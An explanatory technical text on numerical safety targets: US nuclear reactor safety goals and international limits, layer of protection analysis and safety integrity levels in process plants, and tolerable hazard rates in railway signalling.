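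The 1982 and 1983 drafts averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the one within 10 miles. Most people in the larger area live far from the plant and would receive little radiation, so including them would have lowered the average and hidden a higher risk close by. The advisory committee supported the change to 10 miles. It also pointed out that the cancer objective limits individual risk, not societal risk. The objective permits one cancer death every five years if 100,000 people live within 10 miles, and two a year if a million do.

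The NRC's second goal, a qualitative one for society as a whole, was that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. The NRC set no separate numerical target for deaths under this goal. It left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk, and it left out fuel production because it considered that risk small.

### Three arguments for one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years

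The health objectives are hard to apply because an analyst has to predict the accident, the weather, the evacuation and the medical effects. A limit on core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of severely damaged cores per reactor-year, is easier to apply because the analyst has to predict only the accident. By 1981 three groups had arrived at 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year in different ways.

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across the expected number of reactors. For a fleet of 250, the arithmetic is

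250 reactors × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year = 0.025 a year,

or one accident in 40 years. The United States never built that many. With the roughly 95 reactors it has today, the same limit means about one accident a century.

General Atomic, a reactor company, started from the expected life of the whole American nuclear programme. It wanted designers to protect the public fully against any event with at least an even chance of happening during that time, and it put the corresponding frequency at 10⁻⁴. The implied length of the programme follows from the formula for rare events:

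1 − e^(−0.0001 × T) = 0.5, so T ≈ 6,900 reactor-years,

which is about 170 reactors running for 40 years each. An event with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ would then have a 93 percent chance of never happening, and one with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a 99 percent chance. General Atomic's 10⁻⁴ was not a limit on melted cores, however. It marked the boundary of the events that a plant had to withstand without any identifiable injury to the public.

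The advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that cores melt much less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures are hard to analyse. It therefore set its goal at 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and added a separate limit on large releases after a core has melted.

The agreement between these arguments is weaker support than it looks. One is about how often the public would tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island, another is about which events designers should plan for, and the third is about what analysts can demonstrate. Each gives an answer only to the nearest power of ten. The result is also close to the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, so the industry could expect existing plants to meet it.

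The drafts of 1982 and 1983 included the limit of 10⁻⁴, but the final statement of 1986 omitted it. In 1990 the NRC's five commissioners brought it back as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention. They also refused to make numeric risk objectives a condition for a licence because the calculations were still too uncertain. The NRC uses the benchmark mainly to decide whether a proposed requirement would improve safety enough to justify imposing it on existing plants.

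### The limit on large early releases

A damaged core can kill people outside the plant only if radioactive material escapes from the containment building. The greatest danger of prompt deaths comes from a large early release, which happens before people nearby have had time to leave. The United States aims to limit such releases to 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year.

This number, unlike the one for core damage, can be derived from a health objective. The risk of prompt death to an average person within a mile is the frequency of large early releases multiplied by the probability that a release kills that person. Appendix D of the NRC's 2007 feasibility study for a new licensing structure, known as NUREG-1860, took this probability from an accident analysis of the Surry plant in Virginia. The highest value was about 3 percent, for a very large release through a big opening in the containment before people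 could evacuate effectively. Dividing the health objective by it gives

5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year,

or one release in 60,000 reactor-years. The objective of 10⁻⁵ is the next power of ten below. The 3 percent is specific to one plant and to assumptions about evacuation. At a site where a release would kill more than 5 percent of the people within a mile, a reactor could meet the release limit and still fail the health objective.

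The same appendix used a probability of about 0.4 percent that a severe accident would cause a person within 10 miles to die later of cancer. Dividing the cancer objective by this probability gives 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the health objectives alone would permit core damage once in 2,000 reactor-years, five times as often as the benchmark allows. With 95 reactors, that would mean core damage about once every 21 years. The benchmark therefore depends on reasons other than the health objectives, such as the cost of losing a plant and the stress an accident causes people nearby.

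In 1986 the NRC also suggested a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year for any large release, without defining "large". Its staff spent years looking for a definition. They proposed counting any release that could promptly kill at least one person outside the plant. If 1,000 people live within a mile and such a release kills one of them, a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year gives the average person a risk of 10⁻⁹ a year, which is 1/500 of the health objective. In 1993 the staff concluded that any workable definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives it was supposed to represent, and they gave up. The NRC relied instead on the core damage benchmark and a containment that fails in at most one severe accident in ten, which together give a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year.

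### National limits in 2026

Regulators elsewhere use quite different numbers. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations, mostly from member countries of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The table shows some of the answers, per reactor-year.

| Country | Core damage, existing plants | Core damage, new plants | Large or large early release |
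|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴, objective | The same | 10⁻⁵ |
| Japan | 10⁻⁴, objective | The same | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴, limit | 10⁻⁵, limit | 10⁻⁵ for existing plants, 10⁻⁶ for new ones |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴, limit; 10⁻⁵, objective | None listed | 10⁻⁶ for existing plants |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵, objective | 10⁻⁵, limit | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶, limit | 10⁻⁶, limit | "Practically eliminated" for new plants |
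| India | 10⁻⁶, limit | The same | 10⁻⁷ |

The strictest limits on core damage are a hundred times lower than the loosest, but they do not all cover the same accidents. France has one figure of 10⁻⁵ for new plants that includes external hazards and another of 10⁻⁶ that excludes them. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number, although Swedish operators must choose and justify their own. Britain's regulator sets targets for the risk of death and for radiation doses to inform its decisions.

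Countries also define "large release" differently. Several, including Canada, Finland and Japan, use a threshold of 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived substance that can make land uninhabitable for decades. A limit based on this threshold covers accidents that force many people to move but kill nobody promptly, which the American limit on early releases was not designed to cover.

Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* that safety goals need limits of this kind because of the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where radiation caused little direct harm to health but contamination displaced whole communities. In the United States, the NRC's staff once proposed adding to the policy statement that reactors should have no adverse impact on the environment, and making the prevention of severe core damage a separate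 qualitative goal. The commissioners rejected both proposals, according to the transcript of an NRC meeting, but left a statement about core damage in the policy and allowed some wording about the need to minimise environmental effects.

### How much more a large accident should count

The Dutch rule on societal risk penalises large accidents more heavily than any other in the survey. An accident that kills *n* people outside the plant, where *n* is more than 10, may have a frequency of at most

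10⁻³ ÷ *n*² per year.

The Dutch limit for an accident that kills 100 people is 1 in 10 million years, and for one that kills 1,000 it is 1 in a billion years. Britain's nuclear regulator has two figures for an accident that kills 100 people. New sites should at least meet 1 in 100,000 years, and the regulator generally stops pressing for improvement below 1 in 10 million years, which is the same as the Dutch limit.

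The exponent determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be.

| Rule | Exponent | An accident ten times larger must be rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for major industrial sites (2001) | 1 | 10 |
| American advisory committee (1980) | 1.2 | 16 |
| Farmer (1967), for the size of the release | 1.5 | 32 |
| Netherlands | 2 | 100 |

With an exponent of 1, the limit allows the same expected number of deaths per year from accidents of every size. An exponent of 2 treats a hundred accidents that kill 20 people each as no worse than one that kills 200, although ten times as many people die. A regulator might defend an exponent above 1 because a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community, but this reason does not determine how large the exponent should be.

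The Dutch rule also counts only deaths from the immediate effects of radiation, not later cancers. Acute radiation sickness killed only plant workers and firefighters at Chernobyl in 1986, and nobody at Fukushima. The rule would have counted no deaths outside the plant in either of these accidents, the two worst in nuclear power's history, so its severe penalty for large accidents would not have applied to them.

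### Comparison with the accidents that have happened

Power reactors worldwide have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time melted much of a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted down. That is one accident per about 6,700 reactor-years, or one damaged core per about 4,000, compared with the benchmark of one per 10,000.

People disagree about which events to count. In 2012, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or about one per 3,600 reactor-years. Critics of such counts object that a single tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, and that Chernobyl was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building. They also point out that operators made many changes after each accident, so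 the past average overstates today's risk. Including accidents at the early reactors at Fermi in Michigan and Saint-Laurent in France, where some fuel melted, would raise the rate.

If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three in about 20,000 reactor-years. At a true average rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected number would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 3. At 10⁻⁵, the expected number would be 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. The record is therefore compatible with a worldwide average of 10⁻⁴ but not with 10⁻⁵, which Gordon and colleagues describe as a commonly adopted benchmark. Present-day plants may well be safer than the historical average, but there have been too few reactor-years since 2011 to confirm a tenfold improvement.

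Japanese operators calculate core damage frequencies of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per year for their plants. They put the contribution of individual external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, at 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁷ per year. The lowest figure means once in 10 billion years, about twice the age of the Earth. Japan lost three reactors to a tsunami in 2011, and although its plants have better defences now, no record of earthquakes or tsunamis is long enough to support a figure that low.

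Zheng and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same estimates. They argue that if plants' estimates are already 10⁻⁵ or less, a goal of 10⁻⁴ gives owners no reason to improve and may lead them to think they have done enough. With a strict goal of 10⁻⁶, owners would be tempted to adjust the calculation until it passes. They propose keeping the health objectives as a fixed upper limit and having each operator set a target below its own current estimate. The operator would revise this target every ten years and support it with physical improvements. A drawback is that operators would have a reason to start with a high estimate, since their targets would have to be below it.

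### What Part 53 did with the health objectives

The NRC's newest licensing rule, Part 53, does not require applicants to use the health objectives. It is meant for reactors of any technology. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. The rule is optional, as applicants can still use the two older sets of rules, Parts 50 and 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

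An earlier draft of Part 53 would have written the health objectives into law, but the commissioners told the staff to take them out. Under the final rule, an applicant proposes a measure of the plant's overall risk and a level the plant must meet, and the NRC decides whether to approve them. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) says the health objectives remain one acceptable choice. Core damage frequency is another, but it makes little sense for some new designs. In a molten salt reactor, for instance, the fuel may already be liquid, so it is hard to say what a damaged core would be.

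After forty years, commenters still disagreed about the numbers. One wanted the rule to include the health objectives in order to protect public health, while another called the new requirement a back door for those objectives. A third objected that applicants could not be expected to invent a risk measure within a single application when the NRC had needed years to develop its own, and predicted that most would fall back on the health objectives. Another asked how the NRC had derived 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC replied that the history of its safety goals was well documented, and did not change the rule's text. It also repeated the commissioners' position that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

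## Required risk reduction in process plants

Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots calculate a separate failure target for each automatic safety system, rather than applying a general limit like aviation's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The target depends on how often the accident would happen with only the plant's other protections in place. If that is 200 times too often, the safety system may fail at most 1 time in 200. If the other protections already make the accident rare enough, the plant doesn't need the system.

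The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces it to the 1990s, when the American Center for Chemical Process Safety developed it with several companies, including Dow. Some of the companies wanted a quick way to screen accident scenarios, so that fewer would need a full risk assessment.

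### From a scenario to a required factor

The analyst picks one scenario, meaning one accident with one outcome. In this invented example, a vessel overheats and bursts, killing a worker. The analyst first estimates how often the scenario starts, which here is once in ten years, the rate at which the control system that keeps the vessel cool fails.

The next step is to multiply this frequency by the failure probability of each layer of protection. An operator who should respond to a high-pressure alarm fails to do so 1 time in 10, and a relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100:

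0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ a year.

The analyst then compares the result with a tolerable frequency, here 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year:

10⁻⁴ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁷) = 200.

The automatic shutdown system has to reduce risk by a factor of 200, so its probability of failure on demand can be at most 1/200, or 0.005.

Under HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), a protection counts as a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, works independently of the other layers and of whatever started the scenario, and can be checked regularly. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, because someone must also hear it, know what to do and have a valve or pump that responds in time.

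The shutdown system must provide whatever risk reduction the other layers do not, so overestimating their reliability makes its target less strict. If the analyst assumed that the operator fails only 1 time in 100, the required risk reduction factor would drop from 200 to 20.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, divides required reliability into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). Process plants follow IEC 61511, the version for their industry. Railway signalling also uses the four levels.

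| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The shutdown system in the example, with a failure probability of 0.005, needs SIL 2. The probabilities on demand apply to systems that have to act no more than once a year, and the hourly rates to those that act more often or work continuously.

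The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours (8,760). If a system faces one demand a year and fails 1 time in 100, it lets through 0.01 accidents a year. Dividing by 10,000 hours gives 10⁻⁶ per hour. Both 0.01 and 10⁻⁶ mark the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 on their respective scales.

The SIL limits for low-demand and continuous systems correspond to the same accident rate only at about one demand a year. With one demand in ten years, a low-demand system at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 allows an accident every 1,000 years on average, while a continuous system at the same boundary fails dangerously about once in 114 years. Two plants can therefore have systems with the same SIL but very different accident rates.

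The numbers also apply only to random hardware failures. Nobody can measure a comparable rate for design faults such as software errors, so the standard instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter with each level.

If a control system doesn't comply with the standard, the analyst must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, and may not credit an alarm that runs through it with a risk reduction factor above 10. HSE applies the hourly limit even when a plant's records suggest a lower failure rate, partly because people may modify an ordinary control system without the strict checks that a safety system gets. The example's rate of one cooling failure in ten years and the operator's 1 in 10 chance of failure are therefore at or near the best values the rules allow.

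### When two layers share a sensor

As with aircraft parts, the multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that the operator's alarm and the shutdown system in the example both rely on one pressure sensor, which is dead 1 time in 500 when needed, and that each layer's overall reliability is unchanged. If the layers were independent, they would fail together 1 time in 2,000. Because a dead sensor disables both, they fail together about 1 time in 436, and the vessel bursts 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, 4.6 times the tolerable frequency.

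Improving the other parts of the two layers would not solve this, because the sensor alone contributes

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

In the simplest form of LOPA, HSE does not let an analyst count two layers that share a component. Without the operator's layer, the event frequency before the shutdown system acts is 10⁻³ a year, the required risk reduction factor is 2,000, and the shutdown system needs SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. The owner would probably do better to buy a second sensor. A shared component can weaken any layered protections, including the safeguards around AI models.

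### Several causes of the same accident

The original method handles one cause at a time, which can hide most of the risk. In Chambers's example, a ship fills a petrol tank 50 times a year. If the tank overflows in calm weather, the vapour can spread and explode. The tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁷ a year.

Some causes of an overflow are human errors. If workers open the valves to the wrong tank 1 time in 200, they make this error 0.25 times a year. Two other causes are equipment failures, which can lead to an overflow only while the tank is filling, or 14 percent of the year. Three layers can stop an overflow, and each fails 1 time in 10: an alarm with an operator's response, a level check by another operator in the field, and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow. The calculation does not count the alarm as protection against the two equipment failures.

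| Cause | Starts per year | Explosions per year with existing layers | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.014 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Wrong tank | 0.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Ship delivers too much | 0.25 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| Inlet valve fails open | 0.003 | 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ | None |
| All causes together | 0.77 | 21.9 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |

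Each cause alone requires a risk reduction factor of at most 60, but together they require 219. Chambers has seen many studies in which analysts took a single cause from a longer list of hazards and never looked for others with the same outcome.

Even this example seems to contain a shared component. The field operator stops the flow by setting off the trip, which the calculation also counts as a separate layer. If a fault in the trip can defeat both layers, they should count as one under the simple rule. The required factor would then rise to about 2,200 and the level to SIL 3.

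### Where the tolerable frequency comes from

Companies set their own tolerable frequencies. In Britain they usually start from HSE's figures for the yearly risk of death: a limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. HSE based these figures mainly on comparisons with other risks.

The limit for workers is older than HSE's comparison. King's College London's *Concepts of Risk* says that British rules of 1985 set a maximum yearly radiation dose of 50 millisieverts. Data from 1977 suggested that this dose would give about 1 worker in 1,600 a fatal cancer, which was below the limit of 1 in 1,000 already chosen. By 1992 HSE was using a higher estimate, that 50 millisieverts would kill about 1 worker in 400. It kept the limit at 1 in 1,000, so the dose that just met the limit fell to 20 millisieverts.

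HSE said in 2001 that its upper limits reflected international agreements and the activities that are hardest to control. Most industries keep risk well below these limits, so a company normally sets a lower target. The target it chooses can determine what it has to build. Suppose 20 scenarios could kill the same worker and each gets an equal share of the total tolerable risk. The vessel in the first example, which bursts 10⁻⁴ times a year without a shutdown system, would then need the following.

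| Tolerable total for the worker, per year | Share for this scenario | Required factor | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 200 | SIL 2 |
| 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,000 | SIL 3 |

All four totals lie between HSE's limit for workers and its broadly acceptable level. The law still requires the company to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but the SIL calculation doesn't determine which row to use.

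A company can also start from societal risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, begin with HSE's criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people should occur at most once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular on major-hazard sites that HSE has since withdrawn, extended this point into a line with a slope of −1. On that line, accidents that kill at least one person may occur once in 100 years. For an existing plant, Stanley and colleagues go down by a factor of ten to reach the middle of the tolerable range, and by another ten to leave room for other scenarios:

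1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000 a year for a scenario that kills one person.

The vessel in the example would just meet this target with no shutdown system. For a new plant they propose a target of 1 in 100,000, which would require reducing the risk by a factor of 10. Both targets are based on the ministers' judgment that the improved installations at Canvey Island were just tolerable.

### Dividing one person's risk among scenarios

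A limit on individual risk covers everything that could kill a person at work, but LOPA examines one scenario at a time. According to Stanley and colleagues, the industry generally accepts dividing the limit by ten, assuming that about ten similar accidents could affect the same person. They admit the rule is very generic. If 40 scenarios threaten a worker and each reaches a tenth of the limit, the total risk is four times the limit. With only two scenarios, the target for each is five times stricter than necessary.

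The rule for societal risk uses the same number, ten, to represent ten major accidents of similar scale on the site. HSE warns that a site with ten or more petrol tanks may need a separate assessment of their combined risk.

The analyst also has to work out who bears the risk. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians, on a site where 30 operators but only eight technicians share the exposure. If it happens once in 100,000 years, then

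- each operator's risk is 10⁻⁵ × 6/30 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and
- each technician's risk is 10⁻⁵ × 4/8 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

Fewer technicians die, but each of them faces a higher risk from this accident. A target based on the operators would miss this.

Some analysts confuse individual with societal risk when they reason that if a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year is tolerable for one person, an accident that could kill ten must meet a target of 1 in a million a year. Stanley and colleagues have found similar plants whose targets differ by orders of magnitude for no clear reason.

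### The studies after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Regulators and the industry then chose layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable overfill protection should be at similar depots.

HSE's laboratory examined 15 of the resulting studies, seven of them in detail. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) reports a very wide spread in the inputs.

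| Quantity | Lowest value in a study | Highest value in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Events that could start an overflow | 1 in about 4,300 years | 12 a year |
| Chance that all the layers fail | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Frequency of the harmful outcome, before counting the layers | 1 in 4.7 million years | 1 in 26 years |

Some of this variation is real, because the depots handled different fuels in different ways. The analysts may also have disagreed about what counts as a start. It is still hard to believe that the depots differed by a factor of 50,000. One study estimated that a single cause would occur about once in 300 million years. Analysts can get such low figures by breaking a cause into several errors and multiplying their probabilities as if the errors were independent.

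Chambers and colleagues also found these faults:

- Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one.
- Analysts often used low staffing to justify a small chance that anyone would be nearby, then used it again to justify a small chance of death.
- Many figures came straight from example tables in IEC 61511, with little or no evidence that they suited the site.
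- None of the 15 studies explained how the analysts had identified the possible causes.
- Only one tested how much its result depended on an assumption.

Most of the studies used a target of 1 in a million a year for "all risks" without making clear what this covered.

One company had divided its accident frequency by ten to allow for staff training and emergency procedures, but the reviewers thought neither should count. It had also counted a failure of the tank's gauge as a cause and the alarm on the same gauge as a protection. With its proposed measures, it expected 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year and described this as approaching the broadly acceptable level, which is 48 times lower. Based on its own data, the company needed SIL 3, but it recommended SIL 2. The reviewers found SIL 2 reasonable because some of the company's other inputs were too pessimistic. Stanley and colleagues have also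 seen studies in which several errors cancelled out, so correcting them made little difference to the result.

Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or replacement system with a SIL rating, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the problems they had found. In its 2009 guidance, HSE made fully automatic overfill protection at SIL 1 the benchmark for large petrol tanks, rather than leaving the requirement entirely to calculation.

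The operators of about 50 depots then submitted studies based on the new guidance. In *A discussion of some common pitfalls*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) report that some of these studies had better evidence, but that many of the same mistakes remained. In one study, an operator read the tank gauge and a colleague checked the level by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each check an error probability of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. With 50 fills a year, that means one undetected error in 20,000 years.

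People who work together tend to make related mistakes, and HSE warns that in some cases a second check may not reduce the error probability at all. An undetected error would then occur every 20 years. HSE's specialists in human error consider even 1 in 1,000 a very low error rate for one person. None of the studies listed such a specialist among its participants.

Other analysts took their ignition probability for a petrol cloud from data on offshore platform blowouts. Chambers and Pearson also mention an engineer whose company kept a record of the error probabilities it used. He did not know where the values came from and remembered only that the company had always used them.

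## Tolerable hazard rates in railway signalling

Railway signalling engineers set limits on hazards instead of accidents. A signal that shows green when another train is on the track ahead is a hazard, and whether it leads to a collision depends on the timetable, the driver and luck. The tolerable hazard rate (THR) is the highest hourly rate at which the signalling system may cause such a hazard.

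The main European standard, EN 50126, splits the work between the railway operator and the supplier. In *prEN 50126-2* (2015), a draft of the standard's second part from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, the operator works out how hazards lead to accidents and sets the limits. The supplier then looks for causes of each hazard inside its own equipment and shows that the equipment stays within the limit. A companion standard, EN 50129, covers the supplier's evidence for signalling electronics. A hazard can be very broad. For the European Train Control System, which supervises train speed, the EEIG ERTMS Users Group defines one "core hazard", that a train exceeds its safe speed or distance.

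Both parts of EN 50126 date from 2017, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists a December 2024 amendment to the second part. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists the 2018 edition of EN 50129. The international counterpart of EN 50126 is newer, as IEC (2025) has replaced its 2002 edition with a two-part standard. EN 50126 provides methods but no targets, so the operator has to find a tolerable level of risk elsewhere. France and Germany have different rules for this.

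### At least as good as the existing system

The French rule is known as GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "at least as good overall". As Haugen and Rausand explain in *Risk acceptance criteria*, a new rail system must offer a level of risk at least as good overall as that of any equivalent existing system. The anchor is therefore the record of the old equipment. Suppose that the signalling on similar lines has caused four dangerous failures in 80 million operating hours. The limit for its replacement is

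4 ÷ 80,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The Federal Railroad Administration, the American regulator, has developed a similar method. It derives tolerable hazard rates from the calculated total risk of the system or way of working that a new train control system will replace.

A limit based on four failures is uncertain, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly a tenfold range. The word "overall" allows a new system to cause more deaths at the doors if it prevents at least as many in collisions. A system that only equals the old one satisfies the wording, although Haugen and Rausand read the rule as requiring continuous improvement.

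European Union law has a version of this rule, with a safeguard against copying outdated equipment. The European Railway Agency's *Collection of examples of risk assessments and of some possible tools* (2009) explains that the older system must have proved safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions to the new system and work under similar conditions.

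### A twentieth of the lowest death rate

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from a background death rate. "Endogenous" suggests natural deaths, but Haugen and Rausand define the term as deaths from "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest among people aged 5 to 15, and the rule puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year. A new transport system may add a twentieth of that:

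2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ per person per year.

Engineers usually justify the 20 by assuming that about twenty technical systems endanger a person at once. This is a round number rather than a count, like the hundred catastrophic failure conditions in aviation.

The rule's baseline death rate is also too high for a present-day child. HSE's figure for British girls aged 5 to 14 is equivalent to 1.15 × 10⁻⁴ a year for deaths from all causes. The rule uses almost twice that rate for deaths from technology alone. Dividing the British figure by 20 would give at most 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, because technology causes only some of those deaths.

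Like other limits on individual risk, the rule permits more deaths as more people travel. If ten million people each bear an annual risk of 10⁻⁵, it permits a hundred deaths a year. GAMAB would set a much stricter limit for Britain's main lines, where Evans's estimate amounts to one fatal collision, derailment or overrun about every six years.

### From a yearly risk to an hourly rate

The 10⁻⁵ covers the whole transport system, including brakes, doors and platforms. Suppose the operator allots a tenth of it, 10⁻⁶ a year, to signalling. A regular traveller spends 400 hours a year on trains, and a signalling hazard kills that traveller 1 time in 100. The tolerable hazard rate is

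10⁻⁶ ÷ (400 × 0.01) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one hazard in 4 million hours. If ten signalling functions can each cause the hazard and get equal shares, the limit for each is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the band for SIL 3.

Only the travelling time is a measurable fact, and changing any of the inputs can change the required level.

| Change to the example | Limit for signalling, per hour | Limit for each function | Level |
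|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| Signalling gets half of the 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| The hazard kills the traveller 1 time in 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| The person is on trains for 1,600 hours a year | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Each hazard lasts two hours before anyone notices | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

The last row assumes that the traveller makes 400 one-hour trips. If a hazard lasts two hours, the traveller is at risk from any that starts during a trip or in the two hours before it. That is three hours per trip instead of one, so the limit has to be three times stricter.

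### Dividing the rate among functions

If any one of the ten functions can cause the hazard by itself, their rates add up. Only the sum has to stay within 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the shares need not be equal. A supplier could allow 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for a function that is expensive to make reliable and 10⁻⁸ for each of the other nine. The expensive function would then need only SIL 2.

Redundancy lets a supplier meet a strict limit with ordinary parts. Suppose that a computer fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which is 400 times too often for a function with a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The supplier installs two computers and compares their outputs. If they disagree, the system turns the signals red. (Stopping the trains is usually safe, an option that an aircraft in flight does not have.) A hazard now requires the second computer to fail while the first fault is still undetected. If each computer fails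 at rate λ and a fault stays undetected for T hours, the hazard rate is approximately

2 × λ² × T.

The formula includes a factor of 2 because either computer may fail first. With detection after 24 hours, the rate is 2 × (10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well within the limit. With detection after 30 days, it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly six times the limit. The amount by which redundancy can be claimed to reduce the hazard rate therefore depends on how quickly the system detects faults.

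If the system compares the outputs every second, the formula gives one hazard in about 2 billion years. This figure is not credible because it ignores common-cause failures. If 1 in 100 computer failures makes both computers give the same wrong answer, these failures add 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, which is four times the limit. Comparing the outputs cannot detect them. The *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017), written for the EU's railway agency, therefore tells engineers to include shared inputs, power supplies and comparators in the calculation, and to analyse common causes separately.

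### The European design targets

The European Union also has two ready-made targets that do not require a calculation of individual risk. They are in Regulation 402/2013, which sets out how railway companies must assess the risk of significant changes. A 2009 regulation had a single limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for failures that could directly cause a catastrophe. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added a second limit for less severe accidents.

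| Accident the failure could directly cause | Highest rate per operating hour | Level, according to Jovicic |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: typically affects many people and kills more than one | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| Critical: typically affects very few people and kills at least one | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

"Directly" means that no other failure has to occur first. Jovicic's examples are derailment, which could kill many people, and a door opening when it should not, which could kill at least one. Most such failures turn out less badly, so the classification is deliberately cautious. Moving a failure from one class to the other changes its limit by a factor of 100.

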